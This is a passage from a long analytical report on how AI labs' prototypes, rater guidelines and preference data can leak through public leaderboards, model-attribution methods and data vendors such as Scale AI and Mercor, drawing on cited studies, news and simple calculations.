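LMArena disputed much of this. It said that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise, and that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that its rules on testing prototypes had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for.

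LMArena's estimate is close to the calculation above, so LMArena seems right about the effect of luck. The larger gains in the simulation come from real differences between versions, and LMArena argues that helping a developer find its best model is good. That argument doesn't answer the complaint about secrecy, because readers of the leaderboard could see how Meta's chosen version had done, but not how many others Meta had tried or how badly some had scored.

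The two sides also disagreed about how much the conversations are worth. When Singh and colleagues made LMArena data 70 percent of a small model's fine-tuning material, its win rate against a Meta model rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a set of prompts taken from the site, though its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena objected that an AI judge had decided the wins on a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the result was little evidence of how real visitors would vote. But the result does suggest that, apart from rankings, labs have a reason to show prototypes to the public because the conversations give them useful training material.

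### What has changed since

LMArena had already tightened its rules that month because of Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Visitors had judged a version that differed from the one people could download.

Under Arena's April 2026 policy, a developer that wants a public score for a model just before its release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Scores from anonymous testing stay marked as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, but outsiders still cannot see how rejected versions scored. It has not adopted the paper's two strongest recommendations, which were to publish every prototype's score and to limit each developer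 to a fixed number of versions, such as three at a time.

### The artists who opened Sora to the public

OpenAI gave a group of artists early access to Sora, its unreleased video generator, on the condition that they get its approval before sharing any video. On November 26, 2024, some of them put up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could make videos with Sora. Their open letter complained that hundreds of artists were testing the product without pay and that OpenAI was using them for publicity. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and cut off access after about three hours.

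OpenAI had been publishing selected Sora videos since February, so the public mainly gained access to unselected ones. The page sent each request to OpenAI's servers and never contained the model, which is why OpenAI could stop the leak after three hours. A competitor could have tested Sora for weaknesses in that time, but would have learned little about how OpenAI had trained it. Sora went on sale 13 days after the leak.

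The agreement did not prevent the leak, because the artists wanted attention for their complaint more than continued access. Many raters have similar complaints about pay, but they have more to lose because they depend on the work for income.

### Why labs accept this exposure

Labs would not keep putting prototypes on public sites if they thought competitors could seriously harm them by reading the answers. OpenRouter's co-founder Alex Atallah, cited by GeekPark, says labs want to see how people use and judge a model when they don't know who made it. Ox Alpha processed about 23 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in a week, far more use than a lab could arrange with paid testers. Much of the model's publicity also came from programmers arguing over who had made it.

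But how little harm exposure does depends on timing. Z.ai claimed an earlier prototype, Pony Alpha, after five days and Ox Alpha after six, and Xiaomi claimed Hunter Alpha after seven. MiniMax waited 26 days to claim Space Bunny, an early version of its M3.1 Flash. In a week, a competitor can bring forward an announcement but can't train a new model. The same answers might be much more useful six months before the launch, when the competitor could still change its plans.

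Labs also choose what to show. Meta's 27 versions are the closest to an exception, since Meta presumably rejected most of them, but even these seem to have been candidates for a release only weeks away. A paid rater may work on a version that fails at basic chemistry, or on a project the lab later abandons, and may also see grading criteria that show what the lab is trying to fix. No lab is known to have put such a model on a public site together with its grading instructions.

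## Experiments on identifying models and recovering rules from ratings

Observers correctly traced gpt2-chatbot to OpenAI and wrongly traced Hunter Alpha to DeepSeek, but a few famous cases can't show how often such guesses succeed. Researchers have measured the success rate using thousands of answers whose sources they knew. Others have inferred raters' preferences from their ratings. A lab that hides model names and collects only choices between pairs of answers is counting on both kinds of inference being difficult.

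### Identifying a known chatbot

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They used 10,000 of each chatbot's answers to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, and kept the rest for testing. The classifier identified the right chatbot 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from random guessing.

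Much of the identifying information was in the choice of words. Accuracy barely fell when Sun and colleagues shuffled the words in each answer, and it stayed above 90 percent when another model rephrased or translated the answers. Limits on length and formatting also made little difference. In a test on four smaller open models, telling the models to write at most 100 words lowered accuracy from 96.3 to 93.0 percent, and telling them to use plain text lowered it to 91.4 percent. A lab that removed lists and bold type before showing answers to raters would therefore hide only a small part of what a classifier can use.

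Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, needed much less data because they trained a separate classifier for each prompt. They gathered 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models, then trained the classifier to distinguish one target model's answers from a mixture of the others'. Their best simple classifier counted how often each word appeared. On ordinary English prompts, it was right 92 to 96 percent of the time for the seven models they report in detail, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best prompts, often about math or code or in other languages, raised accuracy above 95 percent for most models. Using only the number of words in an answer gave 67 to 78 percent accuracy.

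An accuracy of 95 percent means less when the target is rare. If an observer looked for one of the 22 models among 220 answers, ten from each, the classifier would catch nine or ten of the target's answers and wrongly flag ten or eleven others, so about half of the flagged answers would be mistakes. The problem is easier for someone who knows that a project compares Gemini with Claude, because one answer in every pair must be Claude's.

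*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with one model from each of eight families and 799 open-ended prompts. The classifier identified the right model for 81 percent of the answers, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. This is lower than in the 2025 study, probably because the classifier had more candidates and was trained on only about 640 answers per model. Accuracy fell to 56 percent after the team had a language model paraphrase every answer and removed the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation. A lab that disguised its models this way would spoil its own comparison, because raters would be judging the paraphrases instead of the original answers.

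One result from Modarres and colleagues suggests that seeing answers side by side makes it easier to identify which model wrote each one. A classifier that used only a numerical summary of each answer's meaning was right 66 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 84 percent when they subtracted the average summary of all eight models' answers to the same prompt, which removed what the answers had in common. A rater usually sees two answers instead of eight, so the benefit is probably smaller.

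### Identifying a prototype

All these classifiers learn from labeled samples, which are answers whose source the researcher already knows. An outsider can collect them from any chatbot on the market, but not from a prototype.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, came close to testing this situation. They trained classifiers on about 30,000 texts from one version in each of five model families, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then tested them on three later versions from each family. The accuracy of the method from the 2025 five-chatbot study fell from 99.6 percent on the versions it was trained on to 72.0 percent on the later ones. The accuracy of Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, fell from 99.7 to 84.3 percent. When the type of text and the style of the instructions changed as well, the two methods were 65.3 and 74.3 percent accurate, respectively. Random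 guessing would have been 20 percent accurate.

ATLAS trains five variants of one language model, each to predict the wording of a different model family. For a new text, it scores how well each variant predicts each word or word piece, then chooses the family whose variant has the best average. It caps each one's influence on the average so that a few unusual words don't decide the result.

A classifier trained on labeled samples from older versions can often identify which family a prototype belongs to. It can't detect that the model is a prototype, because it can only output one of the five names it was trained on. It would also assign one of those names to a model from a sixth lab.

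If a project compares the prototype with a competitor's released model, an observer may be able to identify the prototype's answers by elimination. The observer could give the competitor's model the same prompt 50 times, as Huang and colleagues did, and see which of the two answers resembles the results. The observer would have to know or guess which competitor the lab had chosen, and the lab could make the match harder by giving the competitor's model special instructions.

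This possibility weakens the safeguard of hiding model labels from the vendor. If someone at the vendor could restore the labels correctly 97 percent of the time, a true win rate of 60 percent would appear as 59.4 percent, so removing the labels would hide almost nothing about which model was winning.

By late 2026, an observer often didn't need labeled samples to recognize text from the best-known labs' models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave leading models a single text and asked which model had written it, without web access or a list of candidates. The 2,542 texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8 percent of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for 35 percent of those from the other eight labs.

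Some of the texts came from models newer than the one identifying them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, a week before OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and three weeks before Google released Gemini 4 Argon. Opus 5.5 named OpenAI for 94.7 percent of Sol's texts and Google for 98.7 percent of Argon's. It can hardly have learned from either model's answers, so a prototype from one of these labs would probably be recognizable too. However, the texts were fairly long, with a median of about 900 words for news and 2,000 for stories, and a rater often has much less text to judge from.

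A text that resembles Claude's may still come from another company. When Fable 5.2 named Anthropic, it was right only 51 percent of the time, because it also attributed many texts from Chinese labs to Anthropic. The three strongest models in the study attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that both labs trained on Claude's outputs. If Ox Alpha wrote like GLM-5.3, its close relative, a programmer who tried this test on it in August would probably have concluded that Anthropic made it.

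Raters could use the same method by pasting answers into a chatbot, but its owner would then receive the prototype's answer too.

### Telling versions of one model apart

A lab often wants to know whether its newest prototype beats the previous one. Both answers then come from the same model family, which makes identifying the models much harder. The table shows results for closely related candidates. The temperature setting controls how random a model's word choices are.

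| Candidates | Accuracy | Guessing | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen model before and after post-training | 97% | 50% | Sun and colleagues |
| Four sizes of one Qwen model | 60% | 25% | Sun and colleagues |
| Two Llama models, six different pairs | 61–72% | 50% | Modarres and colleagues |
| A model and a smaller one distilled from it, three pairs | 75–99.6% | 50% | Modarres and colleagues |
| One model at five temperatures | 38% | 20% | Sun and colleagues |

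The first row compares a model that only continues text with one that has learned to answer questions. Two prototypes a few weeks apart are probably more like the pairs of Llama models, which a classifier often confused even when it had labeled samples of both.

Without such samples, it is nearly impossible to name a version. In Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of the 1,792 texts written by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab. An engineer on Anthropic's Project Marlin could therefore have discovered that both programs came from Claude without knowing which version was newer.

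### Human readers

Most raters have only their own judgment. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that when the researchers behind the five-chatbot study tried the task themselves with two models, they were right only 60 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The article does not say how many texts they read. They are also a handful of specialists, and a rater who has read one model's answers for six months might do better.

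Some habits are simple enough for a person to learn to recognize. The models in Desai and colleagues' study associated Claude with spaces around its dashes, GPT with curly quotation marks and Gemini with stock phrases and invented sources. Raters can also notice behavior that a style classifier would not measure. Google's raters, for example, remarked on how often Claude refused.

A larger study, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), tested whether 1,054 people could distinguish news written by people from news written by six language models. They could not do so reliably. Participants who reported more expertise in the subject judged more accurately, which might also be true of specialist raters. The study did not ask participants to identify which model had written an article.

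Misidentifying answers makes a rater's estimate of the win rate much worse. If the competitor wins 60 percent of the time and the rater identifies the answers correctly in 65 percent of pairs, the rater will credit the competitor with 53 percent of the wins. The rater then needs about 1,100 comparisons instead of about 90 to rule out a tie, which would take 66 working days instead of six at the pace of Google's Claude project.

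If the lab always shows the same model on the left, a rater can identify it more accurately by combining guesses from several answers. A person who is right about 65 percent of the time on single answers can guess for 25 answers from that side and go with the majority, which will be right about 94 percent of the time if the errors are independent. The low accuracy on single answers is therefore reassuring only if the lab keeps shuffling which side each model appears on.

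### What a set of choices says about the rules

Even a rater who knows which model wrote each answer reports only a choice between the answers. The lab's reasons for wanting that choice are in the guidelines, and someone without the guidelines can learn them only if they can be worked out from many ratings. The Bradley–Terry model, which the coding leaderboard uses to rank models, gives a way to calculate how many ratings that would take.

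The model gives each answer a score, *s*. The chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance of winning. The difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins, so it is measured in log-odds.

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it satisfies, and avoiding an opening disclaimer has a weight of 1.1. If answer B opens with a disclaimer, answer A does not, and they are otherwise equally good, the formula gives A a 75 percent chance of winning.

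An observer who does not know the weight can estimate it by counting wins in such pairs. With 50 pairs and a win rate of 75 percent, the margin of error is 12 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 63 and 87 percent. Those rates correspond to weights of about 0.5 and 1.9. The table gives the results for other numbers of pairs.

| Otherwise equal pairs | Plausible win rate | Plausible weight |
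|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56–94% | 0.2–2.7 |
| 50 | 63–87% | 0.5–1.9 |
| 500 | 71–79% | 0.9–1.3 |
| 2,000 | 73–77% | 1.0–1.2 |

About 20 comparisons can show the direction of the preference. If raters did not care about disclaimers, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen only about 4 percent of the time. One attentive rater could see 20 such pairs in a few weeks and correctly report that the project penalizes disclaimers.

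Estimating a criterion's exact weight takes far longer, and the weight matters when criteria conflict. Suppose naming a drug interaction is worth 2.0, and answer B names it but has two style faults worth 1.1 each. The faults outweigh the benefit by 0.2, so an answer that doesn't name the interaction but has no style faults wins slightly more often. If the faults were worth only 0.5 each, B would win about 73 percent of the time. An observer with 50 pairs for each criterion can't tell which of these two sets of weights the lab is using.

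Absolute rules are harder still to measure. If an answer that could cause serious injury loses all 50 comparisons, the observer can conclude that such answers lose at least about 94 percent of the time, which means a weight of 2.8 or more. The ratings set no upper limit, so the observer can't tell whether the guidelines always put safety first or just give it a very large weight. If neither model ever writes a dangerous answer, the observer can't detect the rule from the ratings at all.

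### Why the reasons are hard to separate

The calculation assumes pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, but such pairs are rare. An answer without a disclaimer is often also shorter and more direct, so a rater may have preferred it for any of these reasons. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe this as a basic difficulty in learning preferences from choices. Their method finds the differences that seem to matter in a set of choices, describes each in plain language and estimates how much weight a person gives it.

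They tested it on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. The plain-language descriptions improved predictions of choices the method had not seen. Letting participants correct the descriptions improved the predictions further, which suggests that people know something about their preferences that a limited set of choices doesn't reveal. A competitor with stolen ratings usually can't ask the raters for corrections.

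The competitor would also have to separate the lab's rules from the raters' tastes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model's weights into a part that all raters share and a part that belongs to each individual. The method recovered individual preferences planted in artificial data. The paper also applies it to two sets of real preferences, where the correct answer is unknown.

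In a lab's project, the shared part would presumably be closer to the guidelines, but it would still include anything else the raters have in common. If they are all lawyers, for example, they may prefer careful qualifications that the lab never asked for. The method also needs a record of who made each choice, which a vendor has but a leaked file may lack.

### Turning preferences back into written principles

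In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the reasons behind preference data as text by searching for the short list of principles that best reproduces the data. The name refers to Constitutional AI, which trains a model from a written list of principles.

A language model first reads pairs of answers and suggests principles that might explain each choice, such as preferring the more concise answer. The procedure groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. It then tests the remaining principles on the data and discards those that do badly. The researchers judge the final list by having a language model follow it to choose between answers and counting how often its choices match the original ones.

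Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested recovered principles on comparisons that the procedure had not used. They tested six sets of language models on three public collections of preferences. A language model given the recovered principles matched 64.5 percent of the original choices on average, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

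The result is better than it may look, because raters often disagree with one another. Even the InstructGPT reward model matched only 72.4 percent of its raters' choices. If 72.4 percent is taken as the practical limit, the recovered principles covered roughly two-thirds of the distance to it from the 50 percent expected by chance. The comparison is approximate because the data came from different projects.

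But a list of principles can reproduce choices that were made using a different list. Clifford and colleagues found that different models proposed principles with different meanings that worked about equally well. Their public data also didn't include a lab's confidential guidelines, so they could not check whether the procedure would recover them. A competitor might correctly predict many of Apple's ratings and still be wrong about the instructions in Apple's manual for raters.

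The recovered lists were also incomplete as instructions. Clifford and colleagues applied the same principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, a model applied each principle separately, and the answer with more votes won. The two methods agreed only 73 percent of the time, because the list had no rule for conflicts between principles. Labs' guidelines often include such rules. Apple, for example, tells raters to fail a harmful answer however helpful it is.

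Changing the language model caused a similar problem. Two different models agreed on which answer a principle favored 73 percent of the time, while one model agreed with itself about 81 percent of the time. An improved procedure rewrote weak principles using examples where they had failed. This raised agreement between the two ways of applying the list to 78 percent, but raised the share of matched choices by only about one percentage point, to 65.5 percent.

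*Auto-Rubric* (2025), a different paper from *Autorubric*, uses preference data to write a rubric. Its method alternates between drawing criteria from individual examples and compressing them into a smaller set. A language model then uses that set to choose between answers. People can read and edit the rubric, unlike the numbers inside an ordinary reward model. A competitor could find such a rubric useful even if the original lab never wrote one like it.

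A competitor with a large file of comparisons can roughly copy the preferences in it without knowing the written rules or understanding why raters chose some answers over others. It can train its own reward model on the file, as OpenAI did with its raters' rankings, and use that model's scores to train its own chatbot. The few hundred choices a single rater might remember wouldn't be enough to do this, but in bulk, a vendor's preference data is more dangerous than the attempts to interpret it suggest.

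### What ratings cannot reveal

Even a perfect reconstruction of the raters' preferences would describe the target of training and leave out most of the method. Four important kinds of algorithmic information are missing:

- The architecture, or how the developer built the network. Differently built models can write the same answer and receive the same rating.
- The computing budget. Ratings can show that a prototype improved, but not whether more computing power was the cause.
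- Optimizer settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.
- The data mixture, meaning the proportions of code, books, web pages and other material in training. Many good legal answers might suggest that the lab had added legal texts, but not how many or at whose expense.

The answers that accompany the ratings can reveal a little more, especially about distillation. Ko and colleagues applied ATLAS to six models whose makers had openly trained them on outputs from GPT, Claude or Gemini. ATLAS identified the correct source for all six, attributing between 63 and 94 percent of each model's texts to that source. A competitor with enough answers from a prototype might notice that the lab had trained it on outputs from another company's chatbot.

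Such a resemblance is weak evidence on its own. ATLAS matched 85 percent of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude, but in that test it could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini. In Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 could name any lab, and it correctly attributed 77 percent of the K2.6 texts to Moonshot.

Simpler settings can be harder to detect than another company's influence. Even with many labeled answers from one model, the classifier in the five-temperature test was wrong more often than right. An optimizer setting affects answers far less directly than temperature does, so a rater is very unlikely to be able to infer one from a rating screen.

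### What other materials state outright

Ratings are an indirect source even for strategic information. Vendors also hold materials in which a lab explicitly states what it wants, and a competitor who obtains them has much less to infer.

| Material | What it reveals directly | What the reader still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Which answer raters chose | Why they chose it and how much each reason counted |
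| Rubric | The criteria for one prompt and often their points | How the lab combines the points into a reward |
| Reference solution | The content, length and form of an answer that an expert considers ideal | Which of its features matter, and whether the lab trains on it or only measures against it |
| Agent environment | The job, the simulated files and tools, and often the test for success | How many attempts the model makes and how the lab learns from them |

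A competitor who saw the lab's rubric could read in one line that a disclaimer loses two points, while one with only the ratings would need about 2,000 well-matched pairs to estimate that penalty precisely. Rubric points are not log-odds, and Clifford and colleagues' results suggest that two judges could apply identical criteria differently, but the competitor with the rubric would at least know what the lab had asked for.

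Reference solutions and environments need even less interpretation, because a competitor can use them for training as they are. If the simulated mining company in Dzieza's example leaked with its emails, spreadsheets and success test, another lab could train its own agent in the same simulated office without knowing anything about the first lab's optimizer.

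## What customers did when a vendor was sold or breached

Labs rarely discuss in public which of their files a vendor holds, but outsiders can more easily see which vendors they keep using. In June 2025 Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, and in March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor. After each event, other labs had to decide whether to keep sending that vendor work. Changing vendors costs money and can delay a model, so a lab that leaves presumably has a good reason, though it may not be a concern about secrecy.

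### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, which valued the company at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, moved to Meta with a few employees to lead a new AI team. According to heise's *After Meta entry*, Wang would report directly to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, while keeping a seat on Scale's board.

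Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a republished Reuters report, says that Google wanted to end all its key contracts with Scale. In the week of the Meta deal, Google talked to several of Scale's competitors about taking over much of the work. It had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17 percent of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025.

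Five people told Reuters that labs competing with Meta feared that working with Scale could expose their research priorities and road maps. These labs often gave Scale proprietary data and prototypes for its raters. The sources were anonymous and Google declined to comment, so this is secondhand evidence of what Google's managers thought. Still, it is some of the clearest evidence that labs worry about what a vendor can see.

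Reuters reported that a single expert annotation could cost as much as $100. At that price, the $200 million contract would buy two million annotations. If one in a hundred compared a prototype with a competitor's product, Scale would have had 20,000 comparisons. That would be enough to calculate a precise win rate, provided Scale knew which model had written each answer.

Meta's stake did not automatically give it these records. Scale said it would remain an independent company and was committed to protecting customer data, and there is no public evidence that Meta obtained any of Google's files. But Wang still knew what he had learned about customers' orders at Scale, and his new job was to help Meta compete with those customers.

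### Why $200 million is not the price of Google's secrets

Google still needed the data after it left, so it did not give up $200 million of work to protect its plans. It gave up only the cost of switching, such as delays, new raters' mistakes and any increase in price. Leaving makes sense when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the rival learns something useful, *L* is the resulting loss and *C* is the cost of switching. Suppose switching cost Google 10 percent of the contract, or $20 million. If Google saw a one-in-ten chance of a leak, it would gain by leaving as long as the leak would cost it more than $200 million. If it thought the chance was one in two, a loss of just over $40 million would be enough. Google could therefore have left without believing that Scale held anything like a full account of how to build Gemini.

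Switching may also have been fairly easy. Two of Reuters' sources said the structure of data-labeling contracts would let Google move quickly. Three said Google had been trying for more than a year to spread its work among more vendors.

Customers had reasons besides secrecy to object to Meta as an owner. Google would have been paying a company half-owned by a competitor, and it might have worried that Scale would assign its best experts to Meta. Scale had also just lost its chief executive. Client documents that Scale had left open on the web were discovered that same month, which gave customers another reason to leave regardless of who owned Scale.

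Price and quality alone do not explain the timing of Google's decision very well. Before Meta's purchase, Google planned to spend a third more with Scale than it had the year before. Within days of the purchase, it planned to leave. The purchase was almost certainly the trigger. Reuters' sources said the reason was secrecy, but Google could have made the same decision simply because it did not want to fund a competitor.

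Google approached other data vendors, and large vendors often serve several labs, so it was evidently still willing to show its work to outsiders. It seems to have objected more to Meta's stake in the vendor, and perhaps to Wang's move to Meta, than to vendors knowing its plans.

### The other customers' choices

Reuters reported that Microsoft was also pulling back from Scale and, citing one source, that xAI was looking to leave. Microsoft declined to comment and xAI did not respond. Because their reasons and spending are unknown, these two cases add little to the evidence from Google's.

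OpenAI's case is better documented but harder to interpret. Right after Meta's deal with Scale, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, indicated that Scale would remain a supplier. She said that companies were bound to buy one another and that OpenAI did not want to "ice the ecosystem" over it. About a week later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was ending the relationship, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025).

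The spokesperson gave quality as the reason. Over the previous six to 12 months, OpenAI had decided it needed more expertise than Scale could provide, because it was building reasoning models and agents. Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Begins 'Phasing Out' Scale AI, but It's Not Because of Meta* concludes that the Meta deal did not influence the decision.

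That conclusion is partly right. Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI had decided to pull back from Scale several months earlier, so Meta's purchase can't have prompted that decision. But a long search for better experts does not explain why OpenAI went from keeping Scale as one of its vendors to phasing it out within about a week. The deal may have led OpenAI to stop using Scale entirely instead of just using it less.

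Scale's competitors had a simpler explanation. Jonathan Siddharth of Turing said neutrality was "no longer optional", and Garrett Lord of Handshake said demand had "tripled overnight". Manu Sharma of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by year-end. All three were trying to win Scale's customers, so their statements were partly advertising.

By September 2025, OpenAI and Google had phased out their work with Scale, according to the Bloomberg article in Claims Journal (2025), and OpenAI had turned to Mercor for more specialized data. Scale had also cut 14 percent of its workforce. In July 2026, 茄子's article for Zhidongxi described Scale as the industry leader and a long-time supplier to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but this describes Scale's history and does not show that any of the three still sends it work. Neither OpenAI nor Google has announced a return, and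 it is unclear whether Microsoft and xAI ever left completely.

### What is known about the Mercor breach

Mercor had gained from Scale's troubles, but nine months after the Meta deal its own customers had to consider leaving. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces Mercor's breach to LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to AI services. The hacking group TeamPCP had attacked a security scanner and obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's login details. On March 27, 2026, it used them to publish two altered versions of the program, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. A computer that ran either version sent its passwords and cloud keys to the attackers, who could use them to log in to a company's systems and copy its files.

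Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The more specific claims are less certain.

| Claim | Source of the claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | The company's own confirmation |
| Attackers took about four terabytes: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of interviews and identity documents | Hacking groups and court filings | No public finding |
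| The breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud | Plaintiff in a lawsuit of April 1 | An allegation |
| Attackers may have obtained labs' labeling protocols and training strategies | Press reports | No public confirmation from any lab |

The Next Web attributes the four-terabyte total to Mercor's own findings but the breakdown to the hackers and the court filings, so the total is best treated as a claim too. A group using the name Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and began auctioning the data, which gave it a reason to exaggerate what the data contained. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor* says the evidence points to TeamPCP instead, though security researchers think the two groups work together.

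The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that at least seven class actions were filed within weeks of the breach. Between them, the plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. The lawsuits do not independently confirm this, because people who sue after a breach usually write their complaints before they can examine the company's records. No court has publicly ruled on what the attackers took.

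Nobody has publicly established that the attackers took any lab's training material, and there is no public evidence that a competitor used any. The reported breakdown has no category for such material, and its categories add up to about 4,150 gigabytes, so they seem to account for everything.

Text takes up very little space. A million side-by-side comparisons with 1,000 words each would need about six gigabytes, less than 3 percent of the reported user database. The records could easily include a file that would help another lab train a model without noticeably changing their total size. Screenshots of a rater's computer may also show a client's task.

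The Next Web also says hackers may have obtained "the blueprints" for some of the world's most powerful models, which probably overstates what a vendor would have. Mercor does not need a model's architecture or training settings to recruit lawyers and collect their work, though a competitor could train on stolen rubrics or preference data.

### Why Meta paused and OpenAI continued

*Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), a republished WIRED report, cites two sources who said Meta had stopped all work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. Other labs were reconsidering their relationships with Mercor. OpenAI did not halt its projects. According to Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach*, a spokesperson said the breach did not affect OpenAI's user data and the company was investigating its proprietary data. The assurance about user data does not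 cover rubrics or prototypes.

Anthropic was reviewing its possible exposure, according to GRC Report, and Google was reportedly doing the same.

An intruder with stolen keys may still have access after a company discovers the breach, so a client might sensibly stop sending new files, even fairly dull ones, until the vendor has changed the keys. The different responses therefore don't necessarily mean that Meta had more to hide or had found evidence that the hackers had taken its files.

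Meta also needed Mercor less than OpenAI did. It owned 49 percent of Scale and could move work there without worrying about a rival's stake. OpenAI had just left Scale and now depended more on Mercor for specialized data. The two labs could have been equally worried and still made different choices, because leaving Mercor would probably have been harder for OpenAI.

A lack of money is unlikely to have stopped Meta, which forecast capital spending of at least $115 billion for 2026. By June, Mercor's revenue from all its customers was running at about $2 billion a year, less than 2 percent of Meta's forecast.

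Legal liability could have mattered too. One class action accused Mercor of illegally sharing background checks and other vetting data with its partners. A large customer might want to avoid involvement in such a case even if it was sure that none of its training data had leaked.

Leaving a vendor also has a different effect after a sale than after a theft. If Google had stayed with Scale, each new project might have given Meta another chance to learn something. A lab that left Mercor could not recover files that hackers had already copied. OpenAI's decision to stay with Mercor is therefore poor evidence that it thought the stolen material was harmless. At most, it suggests that OpenAI expected future work to be safe enough, or had nowhere better to send it.

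Meta had not lifted its pause by July 2026, according to 茄子. A headline that month on *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. A pause of more than three months makes this plausible, but neither company has announced a permanent split.

### Mercor's growth after the breach

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Nearly all of it came from model developers, the customers with the most to fear from a leak. This suggests that labs had not decided that Mercor was unable to keep secrets.

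Nearly half of that period came before the breach, so the total alone is weak evidence of what customers did afterward, and the June figure is more useful. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports co-founder Brendan Foody's statement that Mercor's annualized revenue passed $2 billion that month. Annualized revenue usually means one month's revenue multiplied by 12, which would put June at about $167 million. The other five months would then have averaged $89 million. In June, three months after the breach, customers were apparently buying nearly twice as much as in an average month earlier in the year.

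Mercor does not seem to have kept its customers by cutting prices, either. According to 茄子, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as raters' pay, rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Frightened customers would normally demand discounts, which would lower the margin. But the margin can also rise when a vendor pays its raters less, and Mercor did move people from a $21-an-hour Meta project to one at $16.

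In November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. The investors included Nvidia, Salesforce and the venture firm Benchmark. They presumably asked about the breach and the lawsuits and decided that enough customers would stay. Their decision is weaker evidence about whether customers' secrets were exposed, because investors can profit from a vendor that loses its customers' data as long as those customers keep buying.

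Revenue also doesn't show what customers sent to Mercor. A lab could double its spending after the breach while holding back its newest prototype, removing model names or splitting a project between vendors. Some of the growth may have come from contracts signed before March. The figures rule out a general departure of customers from Mercor, but they can't show that labs trusted it as much as before.

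Labs may have had few alternatives. Mercor can recruit lawyers, doctors and bankers in large numbers. Meta's competitors had reason to avoid Scale, and the remaining vendors, such as Surge AI and Handshake, could also be breached. Foody said in 2025 that many labs wanted to hire raters directly to keep their data secure, but by mid-2026 the labs were buying more from Mercor than ever.

### How knowledge moves through a shared vendor

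A competitor can benefit from a lab's work without obtaining any of its files. Suppose one lab orders rubrics for investment banking, and the vendor finds that former bankers write much better ones when they start from a real spreadsheet. The vendor can use the same approach for the next lab, which then gets part of what the first lab paid to discover.

Vendors can also reveal what labs are ordering. If three labs order organic chemistry in the same month, a salesperson can suggest it to a fourth without naming the others. Raters also carry experience between projects. A lawyer who has spent months finding questions that one lab's model gets wrong can try similar questions on another's.

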